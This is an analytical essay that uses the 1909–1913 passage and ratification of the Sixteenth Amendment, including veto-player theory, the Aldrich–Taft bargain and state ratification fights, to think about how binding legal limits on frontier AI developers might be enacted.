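# The Sixteenth Amendment as a model for enacting binding limits on frontier AI developers

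## The question and the terms it needs

The Sixteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution allows Congress to tax incomes without dividing the tax among the states by population. Congress sent it to the states in July 1909, and on 25 February 1913 Secretary of State Philander Knox certified that enough of them had ratified it. According to the National Archives' *16th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*, conservatives in Congress had proposed the amendment to defeat the income tax permanently, because they believed that three quarters of the states would never ratify it.

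In late 2026, as Congress considers bills to regulate the companies at the front of AI development, it faces a related problem of how to pass a legal limit that powerful parties oppose, including some that its supporters say it would help. Here, a binding constraint is a limit that applies to a developer whether or not the developer agrees, and that carries a penalty for breach. The White House accord, a safety agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not a binding constraint even if the companies keep it, because it is voluntary.

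Such a constraint would bind the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. Meta competes with them, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are not far behind. An American statute can directly bind the four American companies but has much less power over the Chinese ones, a problem the income tax did not raise in the same way.

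Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the Sixteenth Amendment and limits on AI, so this one is an analytical exercise, with the weakness of any argument from one famous success. *Changing the Rules*, by the political scientist George Tsebelis (2025), cites a count of almost 12,000 failed proposals to amend the Constitution, against 27 amendments that passed. According to the source of that count, politicians use such proposals to take public positions, so the raw ratio probably understates the chances of a serious attempt. Even so, the income tax amendment is an unusual case, and it can suggest how a limit on AI might be enacted but not how likely that is.

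### Two routes to a binding rule

The first route changes the Constitution itself. Article V, which Justia reproduces in *Article V of the U.S. Constitution. Mode of Amendment*, sets the votes:

1. Two thirds of the House and two thirds of the Senate propose the text. (Two thirds of the state legislatures may instead call for a convention to propose one, but none of the 27 amendments began that way.)
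2. The proposal goes to the states without a presidential signature. The President has no constitutional part in the process, as the federal guide *The authority to amend the Constitution* explains.
3. Three quarters of the states ratify, through their legislatures or through special conventions, whichever Congress has chosen.
4. The text becomes part of the Constitution everywhere, including in the states that refused it.

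The second route produces an ordinary statute:

1. A majority of the House passes the bill.
2. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members vote to end debate. This vote is cloture, and most bills cannot reach a final vote without it.
3. A majority of the Senate passes the same text.
4. The President has ten days, leaving out Sundays, to sign or veto it.
5. After a veto, two thirds of each house can still enact the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes successful overrides as rare, so Congress usually has to accommodate the President earlier on.

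Several of these steps require a supermajority, a share of the votes above one half. Each supermajority rule creates a blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops the measure. The table gives both, assuming every seat is full and every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment: House | 290 of 435 | 146 |
| Amendment: Senate | 67 of 100 | 34 |
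| Amendment: states | 38 of 50 | 13 |
| Statute: House | 218 of 435 | 218 |
| Statute: cloture in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 41 |
| Statute: President's signature | 1 | 1 |
| Statute: veto override | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |

A constitutional amendment requires larger majorities than a statute, but no single person can block it. The President can veto a bill, and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to enact it, the same vote it needs to propose an amendment. Unlike an amendment, the bill does not also need ratification by the states.

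Congress enacted a tax of 2 percent on incomes over $4,000 in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four. Supporters of the income tax then took the harder route of amending the Constitution. The Sixteenth Amendment did not itself impose a tax but gave Congress the power to do so, and Congress used that power in a 1913 statute. No comparable ruling blocks a limit on frontier AI developers, so a limit would normally need only a statute. Companies could still challenge it in court on free-speech or due-process grounds.

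### Veto players

Counting the votes needed at each step shows how many people must agree, but not how far apart their preferences are. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) offers a theory that covers both. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the House, the Senate and the President in the United States. Others arise from politics, such as the parties in a European coalition government. The theory's main prediction is that significant policy change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

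Placing policy positions on a line shows why. Let 0 stand for no legal duties on AI developers and 10 for very strict ones, with current law at 2. Suppose the House's ideal law is at 7, the Senate's at 4 and the President's at 5, and each accepts any proposal closer to its ideal than current law is. The Senate's ideal is two steps from current law, so it accepts anything between 2 and 6. The President accepts anything between 2 and 8, and the House anything above 2. A new law can therefore fall anywhere between 2 and 6, the range all three accept.

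If the President is at 3 instead, the President accepts only proposals between 2 and 4, and the stretch shrinks by half. If the President is at 1, the stretch disappears and nothing passes without an override, because the President wants a weaker law than the present one while both chambers want a stronger one.

In the first version the President made no difference, because any proposal that satisfied both the House at 7 and the Senate at 4 also satisfied a President who stood between them. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed" and warns that just counting veto players can mislead for this reason. The outcome also depends on the agenda setter, the player who makes the offer. If the House makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can push the law almost to 6. If the Senate makes the offer, it gets its favourite, 4.

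A supermajority rule further narrows the range of changes that can pass. Under majority voting, the chamber's middle member can reasonably represent the whole chamber. If the Senate needs 60 votes, the deciding senator is the sixtieth most willing to change the law, who sits closer to current law than the middle member. If that senator is at 3, the Senate accepts nothing beyond 4, even though its middle member would accept up to 6. In an earlier paper, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis argued that the 60-vote rule builds divided government into American institutions, since a significant bill almost always needs votes from some minority-party senators.

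According to the theory, many veto players with distant preferences are enough to keep policy where it is, but policy may or may not change when there are few. Reducing the number of veto players therefore doesn't guarantee that supporters of an AI limit will succeed, because a single remaining one who opposes the limit can block it.

There is evidence that amendment rules affect how often countries amend their constitutions, though scholars have disputed it. Ginsburg and Melton examined 790 past and present constitutions and found no statistically significant effect. They attributed the differences to a country's habits, or "amendment culture". Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, replied that many of those constitutions belonged to governments that ignored them. He scored 94 democracies by adding up the share of votes required in each elected body, with adjustments for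 details such as how much two chambers differ. Greece, for example, requires three fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in the next, which comes to 0.6 plus 0.5, or 1.1. Countries with higher scores amended less often. The correlation was about −0.34, so the score alone accounts for roughly a ninth of the variation between countries. That is enough to reject the claim that the rules do not matter, but it leaves room for politics to explain much of the rest.

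The events of 1909 also do not fit easily with the theory's assumption that a veto player rejects anything it likes less than what it would otherwise get. Conservative leaders voted for an amendment they did not want because progressives were trying to attach an income tax to that year's tariff bill, and an amendment that they expected the states not to ratify seemed safer. The model can account for this calculation, but it does not explain why the leaders misjudged the states, and the outcome depended on that mistake.

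### Supermajority and unanimity

Requiring three quarters of the states to agree is a high bar, but it differs in kind from requiring unanimity. Under a supermajority rule, the states form one collective veto player, and no single state has a veto. Twelve of today's 50 states could refuse an amendment and still be bound by it. Under unanimity, each member is a separate veto player, so the least willing member decides how far the group can go.

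Tsebelis's example in the 2000 paper is the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Its governments normally decided by unanimity under an informal understanding called the Luxembourg compromise. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, introduced qualified majority voting for much of the Community's business. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the Community completed its single market within five years. The new rule was not the only reason, because the governments that adopted it already wanted a single market. They also had to adopt it by treaty, which required unanimous consent. A group that starts from unanimity therefore needs its reluctant members to agree at least once, to give up their vetoes.

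Whether AI developers are veto players depends on the instrument. In lawmaking they are not. No step on either route requires their consent, just as none required the consent of the people who would pay the income tax. They have to work through legislators and presidents, who do hold vetoes. In a voluntary agreement, each company decides whether to sign, and those that don't are not bound by it. If the signatories will hold back only when every serious rival does the same, each rival in effect has a veto over the whole agreement.

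### Who gains and who pays

The nominal beneficiary of a measure is the party its supporters say it will help, whether or not that party wants it. For the income tax, this was the farmers of the South and West, who sold their crops cheaply and paid high prices for manufactured goods. Their organisations had campaigned for a graduated income tax for decades. The people who would pay it were a different and much smaller group. In 1913, according to the National Archives, less than 1 percent of the population paid the tax, at a rate of 1 percent of net income. Since the tax was not intended to benefit them, their opposition needs no special explanation.

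Frontier developers would occupy both positions. A limit would delay their products and require them to spend money on safeguards, yet some of them say they want one. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, publicly argued for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. Their OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict it. Under the proposal, the laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

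A company can hold that view sincerely and still refuse to stop on its own. If it halts while its rivals continue, it loses ground and the danger remains, whereas if they all halt, the danger falls and it keeps its place. A shared limit could therefore leave every developer better off than an unrestrained race would, although each would do better still if it alone were exempt. A less generous reading is that a firm near the front gains from any rule that keeps its challengers from catching up.

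On either reading the developer is a nominal beneficiary, unlike the wealthy opponents of the income tax, whom reformers before 1913 had to outvote. Supporters of an AI limit might persuade some of their opponents, but OpenAI's proposal is only modest evidence of this. It concerns an agreement among laboratories, and a company may favour such an agreement while opposing a statute that sets the limit for it and penalises violations.

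## How conservative leaders came to propose the income tax amendment in 1909

### Why the tax needed an amendment

Congress had taxed incomes during the Civil War, at rates that reached 10 percent, and let the tax lapse after 1872. When western Democrats and Populists, whose party had its base among farmers, attached a new income tax to the tariff act of 1894, the general view was that Congress had the power to tax incomes. A stockholder named Pollock sued to stop the Farmers' Loan and Trust Company from paying the tax, and his case reached the Supreme Court in 1895.

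The justices heard the case twice. At the first hearing, with one justice absent, a majority held that a tax on rents was equivalent to a tax on land and was therefore a "direct tax". They split four to four on most of the other questions. At the second hearing, five of the nine held that a tax on income from personal property, such as dividends and interest, was also direct. The Constitution requires direct taxes to be divided among the states by population, and Congress had not done this, so the majority struck down the whole tax. Ekirch (1981), in *The Sixteenth Amendment*, points out that the absent justice returned and voted to uphold the tax. Another justice must therefore have changed sides, and historians have long puzzled over which one.

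Roughly, a direct tax falls on people or their property, and an indirect tax falls on a transaction such as an import or a sale. Before 1895 the courts had generally treated only head taxes and land taxes as direct. Apportionment means that each state's residents together pay a share of the total equal to the state's share of the national population. Congress therefore has to fix a total, divide it among the states by population, and set a rate in each state that will raise its share, rather than one rate for the whole country.

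Champ Clark of Missouri, the Democratic leader in the House, said in the 1909 debate that Arkansas had a sixth as many people as New York, but New York had thirty times as much property (Congressional Record, 1909). Suppose taxable income stood in the same proportion, at $100 million in Arkansas and $3 billion in New York, and Congress wanted $70 million from the two states. If the tax were divided by population, Arkansas would owe $10 million, or 10 percent of its taxable income, and New York would owe $60 million, or 2 percent. A tax meant for the rich would therefore have its highest rates in the poorest states, and exempting small incomes would widen the gap, because a poor state has fewer people above the exemption to pay its share.

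Samuel McCall, a Massachusetts Republican, also defended apportionment on principle in the same debate. He regarded the rule on direct taxes as part of what the large states got in return for giving the small states equal votes in the Senate when the Constitution was written. By 1909, he said, states with a sixth of the population elected a majority of the Senate. He expected five states to pay nine tenths of an income tax while holding about a ninth of the Senate's seats. Ebenezer Hill of Connecticut cited the inheritance tax that Congress had used to pay for the Spanish-American War. In its last full year, six states had paid about $3.8 million of the $4.8 million collected. Supporters of the income tax did not dispute that it would fall mainly on the Northeast, where wealth was concentrated.

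The ruling left Congress some options other than an amendment. It covered only income from property, so Congress could still have taxed wages and salaries without apportionment, but such a tax would have spared the rents, dividends and interest on which the largest fortunes depended. Congress could also pass the same tax again and hope that new justices would reverse the decision. Justice Harlan, in dissent, thought the ruling had in practice left only an amendment. In the 1908 presidential campaign, the Democrats called for one, while William Howard Taft, the Republican candidate, said that a suitably drafted statute would be enough. Within a year, the Democrats were backing a statute and Taft was backing an amendment.

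### The votes for an income tax in 1909

Taft called Congress into special session in March 1909 to revise the tariff, the tax on imports that protected American manufacturers and supplied much of the government's revenue. Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island managed the tariff bill in the Senate. He chaired the Finance Committee and was the most powerful of the Regulars, the conservative, business-aligned Republicans who led Congress. The House had added an inheritance tax to help close the government's deficit. Aldrich's committee removed it after state legislatures objected that they already taxed inheritances, and the bill then needed another source of money.

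Joseph Bailey, a Texas Democrat, proposed a tax of 3 percent on the net incomes of individuals and corporations. He wanted to cut import duties on common necessities and replace the lost revenue with the income tax. Albert Cummins of Iowa belonged to the Insurgents, the progressive Republicans who had broken with the Regulars over the tariff and the income tax. He proposed a graduated tax on individuals, from 2 percent on incomes between $5,000 and $10,000 to 6 percent above $100,000. He left corporations out because a 6 percent tax on a large company would also have fallen on its small stockholders. The two then merged their plans into a tax on incomes above $5,000, which by Taft's account had a flat rate of 2 percent. Cummins and his allies hoped that the Court's newer members would uphold it.

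Aldrich had reason to worry about the tax's yield as well as its principle. It would have raised $150 million to $200 million a year, far more than the deficit, and Congress could have used the surplus to cut tariffs deeply. He accused Bailey of wanting to destroy the protective system. In *How a Tariff Fight Created the Federal Income Tax*, Magness (2026) argues that the amendment grew out of a plan to replace tariff revenue, and that later writers have wrongly turned it into a progressive triumph over inequality. He is right that the tariff drove the fight in the Senate, but many supporters wanted redistribution too. Cummins's original rates rose with income, and Clark told the House that Democrats wanted to tax "the swollen fortunes of the land". Tariffs raised prices for ordinary buyers, so replacing them with a tax on incomes above $5,000 would have shifted the burden to people with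 higher incomes, whatever Bailey's reasons were.

According to Magness, after three weeks of counting votes Aldrich was still three short of passing his tariff without the income tax. Taft wrote to his brother that Bailey had the support of nineteen Republicans and all the Democrats. Supporters of the tax were close to passing it as an ordinary statute. The Regulars had no reason to offer an amendment without that threat, and their leaders conceded one because they feared losing.

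### The bargain

On 16 June Taft sent Congress a message recommending an immediate 2 percent tax on corporations' net income and a constitutional amendment allowing a federal income tax (UPI, 1909). The corporate tax was legally an excise on doing business as a corporation, a kind of tax the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to levy without apportionment. Republicans who had been leaning towards Bailey and Cummins could now reject an income tax that year while voting for a tax on corporate wealth and for the power to tax incomes later.

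Taft settled the details with Republican leaders over dinner at the White House. The guests included Aldrich, Speaker Joseph Cannon, Senator Elihu Root of New York and Sereno Payne, who chaired the House's tax committee. The newspaper report *$30,000,000 Will Be Raised* (1909) also lists Secretary of State Knox, who later certified the amendment.

It is unclear whose idea the bargain was. In a letter to one of his brothers, Taft insisted that Aldrich had come to him and that he had not yielded to Aldrich. When Bailey asked in the Senate which of them had suggested the plan, Aldrich replied that the conversation was private. The Commoner, Democratic leader William Jennings Bryan's weekly paper, printed the exchange on 9 July.

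Taft's reasons for wanting the amendment differed from Aldrich's, and he explained them that September in his *Address at the Auditorium in Denver, Colorado* (1909). He opposed a general tax on personal incomes in ordinary times because it required officials to examine people's private papers and rewarded those who lied. But he wanted the government to be able to levy one in a war or other calamity, as it had during the Civil War. The amendment would also let Congress extend the corporation tax to bondholders, whom the drafters had left out because of the *Pollock* ruling. And he thought passing a law the Court had already rejected would drag the justices into politics.

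Taft was equally open about the tactics, telling the Denver audience that the income tax had seemed likely to pass and that its opponents had sought a compromise to draw away enough Republicans to stop it. He still hoped the states would ratify the amendment, and in his June message he had predicted that the people would secure its adoption. Buenker (1985), in *The Income Tax and the Progressive Era*, concludes that Taft's administration forced the amendment on hostile Regulars and then used its influence with Republican legislators in several states to get it ratified. Buenker also argues that pressure from Democrats and Insurgents produced the offer of an amendment, so the tax was not a conservative project from the start.

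Aldrich and his ally Henry Cabot Lodge kept other senators from rewriting the corporation tax on the Senate floor. According to The Public's *The Tariff in Congress* (1909), Lodge moved to replace the income tax with an unrelated provision on foreign tariffs. Aldrich then moved to replace Lodge's text with the corporation tax. Senate rules allowed no further layer of amendment, so senators had to accept or reject Aldrich's text as it stood. After Aldrich's text won, Lodge withdrew his own.

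The main votes came within eleven days:

| Date in July 1909 | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July, Senate | Put the corporation tax in place of the income tax | 45 | 31 |
| 2 July, Senate | Adopt the corporation tax | 60 | 11 |
| 5 July, Senate | Send the amendment to state conventions instead of legislatures | 30 | 46 |
| 5 July, Senate | Propose the amendment | 77 | 0 |
| 12 July, House | Propose the amendment | 318 | 14 |

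Ekirch gives both vote counts on the amendment, with their pages in the official record. Voteview's roll-call entry, *61st Congress > House > Vote 28*, has the same figures for the House.

The first of these votes defeated the immediate income tax, with only seven Republicans siding with the Democrats. If Taft's earlier count of nineteen was right, Bailey and Cummins lost twelve votes because of the bargain. Eight senators changing sides would have reversed the result. The final tariff act set the corporation tax at 1 percent because officials found that this would raise the $25 million they needed, which was between an eighth and a sixth of what the income tax would have raised.

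Congress approved the amendment by lopsided votes despite a good deal of disagreement. Democrats had asked for an income tax amendment in their platform and could hardly oppose it. Clark said they would much rather put an income tax in the tariff bill, but would vote for the resolution, "hoping for the best". Payne said he was "utterly opposed" to an income tax in peacetime, but he voted for the amendment so that the country could levy one in a great war. McCall asked why the text did not limit the power to wartime if war was the purpose. Taft answered in Denver that nobody could define in advance what would count as an emergency.

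### Why ratification looked doubtful

With 46 states in 1909, the amendment needed approval from 35 legislatures, so twelve refusals would stop it. Both chambers of a legislature had to approve, so, as Clark told the House, opponents could block the amendment by holding up the state senates in twelve states, or 12 of the country's 92 legislative chambers.

On 16 July The Commoner (1909) reprinted a forecast of where the trouble would come:

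| Doubtful states | Reasons in the forecast |
|---|---|
| New York | The largest individual fortunes |
| Pennsylvania and the New England states | Fear that an income tax would undermine the protective tariff |
| California | The railway owner E. H. Harriman's influence over the legislature |
| Utah | Senator Reed Smoot, a close ally of Aldrich, and the Mormon church |
| Alabama and Florida | New York investors |
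| Louisiana | New York investors, and a Democratic senator who regularly voted with Aldrich |

The six New England states bring the total to thirteen, one more than the opponents needed. According to the forecast, the opponents would also have almost unlimited money, while nobody would pay for a campaign in favor of the amendment. In the East they could repeat Root's Senate argument that the West wanted the East to pay the government's running expenses.

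The Regulars had allies in many of these legislatures. State legislators still chose United States senators, so a senator who led his party in Washington usually had supporters in his state capitol. Some legislatures also heavily underrepresented cities. Clark claimed that 11 percent of Rhode Island's voters controlled both houses of its legislature. Adin Capron, a Rhode Island Republican, corrected him on a detail, saying that Providence, the largest city, had a sixth of the seats in the lower house. Clark asked whether it ought to have half, and Capron said no.

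On 5 July, Bailey tried to bypass the legislatures by asking the Senate to require ratification by special state conventions. Voters would have elected delegates to decide only this question, which Bailey argued would keep local issues out of the decision. All the Democrats except Virginia's two senators supported the proposal, as did five Republicans, but it failed by 46 votes to 30. Representative Robert Henry of Texas gave notice of the same change in the House. The Republicans' resistance fits the suspicion that they were counting on friendly legislatures, but it is weak evidence, because the states had ratified every earlier amendment through their legislatures and a senator could have preferred the customary method for its own sake.

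Not everyone expected a defeat. Edgerton (1909), writing in an Oregon newspaper that August, thought the amendment as good as adopted because he wrongly believed that the states had never failed to ratify one Congress sent them. They had ratified fifteen of the previous nineteen, which should still have worried anyone relying on them to refuse. Counting on twelve states to refuse was also riskier than it looked, because Congress had set no deadline. A legislature that rejected the amendment could vote again after the next election, while ratification was, on the usual view, final.

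### Did the Regulars expect the states to refuse?

Surviving statements from 1909 support only part of the National Archives' account, in which conservatives counted on the states to reject the amendment. Aldrich made the most famous of these on 29 June, when he told the Senate he would vote for the corporation tax "as a means of defeating the income tax". A Utah newspaper carried nearly the same wording under the headline *Aldrich Will Vote for the Corporation Tax to Defeat Income Tax*, but it and the newspaper quoted here may have used the same wire report.

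Aldrich was explaining his vote on the corporation tax, and the income tax he meant to defeat was the one Bailey and Cummins had before the Senate. He said nothing in that exchange about how the states would vote on the amendment. He gave other reasons for his vote, including the deficit, loyalty to a Republican president and respect for the Supreme Court. He wanted Congress to repeal the corporation tax or reduce it to almost nothing after two years.

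Later writers have tended to conflate the two measures. The historian David Sicilia, writing for HistoryNet in 2013, applies almost the same quotation to Taft's whole approach and uses it to support the view that Aldrich thought the amendment would fail. Sicilia also quotes better evidence from a newspaper in Aldrich's home state, the *Providence Evening Bulletin*, which wrote that Aldrich backed the amendment only to stave off "the immediate enactment of an income tax law". This is contemporary and concerns the amendment, but it describes a wish to delay the tax rather than a belief that the amendment would fail. Magness, who disagrees with the usual story on much else, also writes that Aldrich was confident the states would refuse to ratify, but gives no source.

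In the debates of 1909, talk of the amendment failing came mostly from the Regulars' opponents. Cummins said on 30 June that he would vote for it "without the slightest hope" of its becoming part of the Constitution, because he was sure that minorities in twelve states could block it. The Utah report *Senator Cummins Gives His Views on Corporation and Income Taxes* records his accusation that the Finance Committee proposed the amendment for the same reason as the corporation tax. William Borah of Idaho, another Insurgent, predicted that the men now advocating the amendment would fight it in their own states. Clark called it a scheme to keep Congress from passing an income tax at once, but he believed that enough states would ratify it and that this would disgust the Republican leaders. These men knew Aldrich and had watched the bargain take shape, but they were also losing to him and had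 good reason to describe his motives unkindly.

Some Republicans contradicted them at the time. According to The Commoner, Frank Flint of California, who managed the corporation tax for the Finance Committee, answered Borah that he would support the amendment in his own state and expected it to carry. Root said he would urge New York's legislature to approve it, although he thought an income tax unwise. McCall warned the House that the text was liable to become a permanent part of the Constitution, and he and Hill voted against it. If the two had been certain that the states would reject the amendment, they could have voted for it without risking an income tax.

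Aldrich probably thought the amendment would fail. Forecasts listed more than enough doubtful states to defeat it, and even Cummins, who wanted it to pass, had given up hope. But the evidence for Aldrich's private expectation is indirect, and the bargain would have made sense to him even if he had thought the odds were even. The Bailey–Cummins tax would have become law with the tariff that summer. The amendment delayed any general income tax until 35 legislatures had ratified it and Congress had then passed a separate law to impose the tax. In 1909 the Regulars led both houses and could expect to influence that law. By the time Congress wrote it in 1913, Aldrich had retired and the Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency.

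## How the states ratified the amendment, 1909–1913

### The order of the votes

Alabama ratified the amendment on 10 August 1909, although the forecast that July had put it among thirteen doubtful states. Five days earlier, Georgia's Senate had voted 37 to 2 against considering the amendment that session. According to The New York Times' *Georgia Avoids Income Tax* (1909), senators feared that Washington would waste the new money without lowering the tariff. One senator who wanted a vote blamed lobbyists but would not name them. Georgia ratified the amendment the following summer.

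The official dates, from the Government Publishing Office, fall into a few clusters:

| Period | States that ratified | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| August 1909 | Alabama | 1 |
| February–August 1910 | Kentucky, South Carolina, Illinois, Mississippi, Oklahoma, Maryland, Georgia, Texas | 9 |
| January–July 1911 | Ohio, Idaho, Oregon, Washington, Montana, Indiana, California, Nevada, South Dakota, Nebraska, North Carolina, Colorado, North Dakota, Kansas, Michigan, Iowa, Missouri, Maine, Tennessee, Arkansas, Wisconsin, New York | 31 |
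| April–June 1912 | Arizona, Minnesota, Louisiana | 34 |
| 31 January–3 February 1913 | West Virginia, Delaware, Wyoming, New Mexico | 38 |
| 4 February–7 March 1913 | New Jersey, Vermont, Massachusetts, New Hampshire | 42 |

New Mexico and Arizona became states early in 1912, which raised the number of ratifications required from 35 to 36. West Virginia's vote on 31 January 1913 left the amendment one state short. Delaware, Wyoming and New Mexico all ratified it on 3 February, and a Utah newspaper reported under the headline *Income Tax Ratified* that they had brought the total to 38 states, two more than necessary.

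Published lists of ratification dates differ by a few days because they count different events. A Department of State memorandum of February 1913 dated the Oklahoma and Texas ratifications by the governor's signature, but Kentucky's by the legislature's vote. Kentucky's legislature had voted before the governor forwarded the resolution from Congress. Tax protesters later argued that irregularities like these made the amendment void. Law professor Erik Jensen replies in *News Flash* that the process was sloppy but valid, and that the responsible officials considered the problems in 1913.

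Several states rejected the amendment before ratifying it. Arkansas rejected it in the session that began in January 1911 and ratified it that April. Vermont and New Hampshire also rejected it in early 1911, then ratified it in 1913, when their votes no longer affected the result. A newspaper item from early 1911, reprinted in the Milton Observer's *Milton and the Income Tax* (2019), reports that Ohio had also rejected the amendment the year before, under the Republicans. The official list has no Ohio rejection, so the resolution may have failed in only one chamber.

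The regional pattern shows how much the amendment depended on states that expected to pay the tax. Buenker counts ratifications in 18 of 19 western states, 12 of 13 southern ones and 13 of 16 northeastern ones. These add up to 43, one more than the official total. The southern figure should be 11, because Buenker himself names both Virginia and Florida as refusing. His regions have the right number of states if Maryland, Delaware and the industrial Midwest are counted in the Northeast and Oklahoma in the West.

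| Region | Ratified by 3 February 1913 | Ratified in the end | Never ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (19 states) | 18 | 18 | Utah |
| South (13 states) | 11 | 11 | Florida, Virginia |
| Northeast (16 states) | 9 | 13 | Connecticut, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island |
| All 48 states | 38 | 42 | 6 |

The South and West together supplied 29 of the 36 ratifications required, so supporters had to win at least seven states in the Northeast.

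### New York

No state had more to lose than New York, whose residents would pay a very large part of any income tax. Its Republican governor, Charles Evans Hughes, sent the amendment to the legislature on 5 January 1910 and recommended rejecting it. Hughes said he wanted the federal government to be able to tax incomes without apportionment, but he objected to the words "from whatever source derived" because, read naturally, they would cover the interest on bonds issued by states and cities.

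Investors accepted lower interest on those bonds because the interest was tax-free. Suppose New York could borrow at 4 percent and Congress then taxed the interest at 2 percent. Investors would need about 4.08 percent to keep the same return, which would cost the state roughly $80,000 a year on every $100 million it borrowed. That is a small sum, but Hughes worried more about the power to tax than about the initial rate. He quoted an old Supreme Court opinion to argue that a government able to tax lightly can also tax heavily.

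No clause of the Constitution expressly protected state bonds from federal taxation. Judges had inferred the protection from the federal system, reasoning that neither level of government could survive if the other could tax its operations at will. In *Pollock*, the justices split over the meaning of a direct tax but all agreed that Congress could not tax interest on municipal bonds. Hughes doubted that such an inference would survive an amendment that covered income from every source.

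Root, who had promised in 1909 to support the amendment in New York, answered Hughes in a letter that the legislature received on 28 February. He argued that the amendment was one sentence with one subject, the removal of apportionment. *Pollock* had made apportionment depend on where income came from, so the drafters wrote "from whatever source derived" to end that distinction. Hughes's reading, Root argued, required ignoring the rest of the sentence. Root also answered the complaint that New York would pay too much. The city was rich, he wrote, because it was the financial centre of a whole country and drew people who had made fortunes in other states.

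Senator William Borah of Idaho argued from precedent in *Income-Tax Amendment*, an article for the *North American Review*. The 1864 income tax had expressly covered interest on state securities and the salaries of state officers. Congress's taxing power was already worded broadly enough to include them, but the courts had still protected the states. Borah expected the courts to do so again because the amendment left the federal system unchanged.

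New Jersey's Republican governor, John Franklin Fort, said in a message printed in The Commoner that the citizens of the states chose Congress, and he thought no Congress that set out to damage the states could win election. The Columbia economist Edwin Seligman argued that even a federal tax on bond interest would do the states no special harm if it fell on all securities alike. Buenker recounts that Cordell Hull, a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, told Hughes that governors had no part in amending the Constitution and no business commenting.

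Root and Borah had the better reading of the text, but Hughes was right that the states would be depending on judges. When Congress passed an income tax in 1913, it exempted interest on state and local bonds. In 1916 Hughes, by then a Supreme Court justice, joined a unanimous decision that the amendment's whole purpose was to remove apportionment. In 1988 the Court held that Congress could tax the interest after all. It did so because it had abandoned its old view of governments' immunity from each other's taxes, not because of the four words Hughes had objected to.

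Borah suspected that Hughes was one of those who praised the income tax in general but opposed every practical way of getting one. Buenker finds it hard to judge how sincere Hughes was. Hughes's objection gave opponents in other states a respectable argument. Connecticut's governor used it, as did a Massachusetts legislative committee and lawmakers in Louisiana, South Carolina and Utah.

New York's legislature came close to ratifying in 1910, although Governor Hughes opposed the amendment. On 20 April the Assembly, the lower house, defeated the resolution by two votes. An Albany dispatch headed *Still Have Chance to Secure Income Tax* reports that the sponsor, Murray, immediately moved to reconsider so that the Assembly could vote again. The session ended without ratification. Hughes left for the Supreme Court in October, and in November the Democrats won the governorship and both houses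 of the legislature.

The new legislature ratified the amendment on 12 July 1911. By Buenker's count, Irish, Jewish and German Democrats representing inner-city districts in New York City and Buffalo cast more than half of the votes in favour. Most belonged to the network around Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated New York City politics. Many tax experts regarded Tammany as the opposite of good government, but they needed its votes for ratification.

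Thirty-eight states had ratified the amendment by 3 February 1913, so it could have succeeded without New York. But nobody could have known that in 1911, when a second refusal from the state that expected to pay the most income tax might have encouraged its neighbours to refuse too.

### Different reasons for the same vote

Buenker found alliances like New York's across the country. He attributes the income tax to groups that came to support it separately, for different but compatible reasons. They never formed a single movement with a stable membership and a common programme.

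Farmers had been the most consistent supporters of a federal income tax. Their wealth was in land, buildings and tools, which a tax assessor could see, while rich people in cities could hide their shares and bonds. Local property taxes therefore fell heavily on farmers, and tariffs raised the price of the goods they bought. Farmers expected an income tax to reach the wealth that escaped both. When the tax took effect, they made up about 3 percent of the people who paid it.

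Organised labour favoured an income tax because wage earners spent most of their pay on necessities, so taxes on goods took a larger share of their income than of a rich family's. The American Federation of Labor, the main national union body, endorsed an income tax in 1906. In 1913 wage earners made up half of 1 percent of those who paid the income tax.

Tammany and similar urban machines, the party organisations that exchanged jobs and services for votes, also needed money. They had long raised it by taking a cut from government contractors and officeholders and selling protection to illegal businesses. Reformers were attacking those practices while voters demanded more from city government. A tax on large incomes suited the machines because few of their own voters would have to pay it. In New Jersey, legislators of Irish, German and Slavic descent from the industrial north cast 30 of the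 49 votes in favour.

Economists and tax officials, many of them in the National Tax Association, wanted revenue that governments could predict. *The Federal Income Tax*, by Blakey and Blakey, describes how tariff receipts rose and fell with business conditions and bore little relation to what the government needed. The experts helped the income tax lose its reputation as a radical scheme. In the legislatures, however, supporters talked about fairness much more often than sound administration.

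The Insurgents also wanted a fairer tax, and they could win votes in midwestern and western states where the Democrats were weak. Most Insurgents wanted smaller tariff cuts than southern Democrats did. Many southerners supported the amendment mainly as a way to lower the tariff. One Georgia legislator, quoted by Magness, called it a "club" for beating down the protective tariff. Bailey, whose proposal for an immediate income tax had failed in 1909, toured state capitols to urge ratification.

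These groups disagreed about a good deal. Westerners hoped the tax would pay for federal projects in their region, and northeastern opponents warned their own voters that it would. Many workers who liked the income tax believed that high tariffs protected their jobs. But the amendment before the legislatures was thirty words long and set no rate, exemption or use for the money. The legislatures could only accept or reject it, so its supporters did not have to settle their differences until Congress wrote a tax.

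They did all expect that most people would never pay. Buenker compares the $3,000 exemption in the 1913 law with an average household income of $827, so a typical household would have had to earn more than three and a half times as much before owing anything. Even 79 percent of bankers earned less than the exemption, as did 96 percent of teachers.

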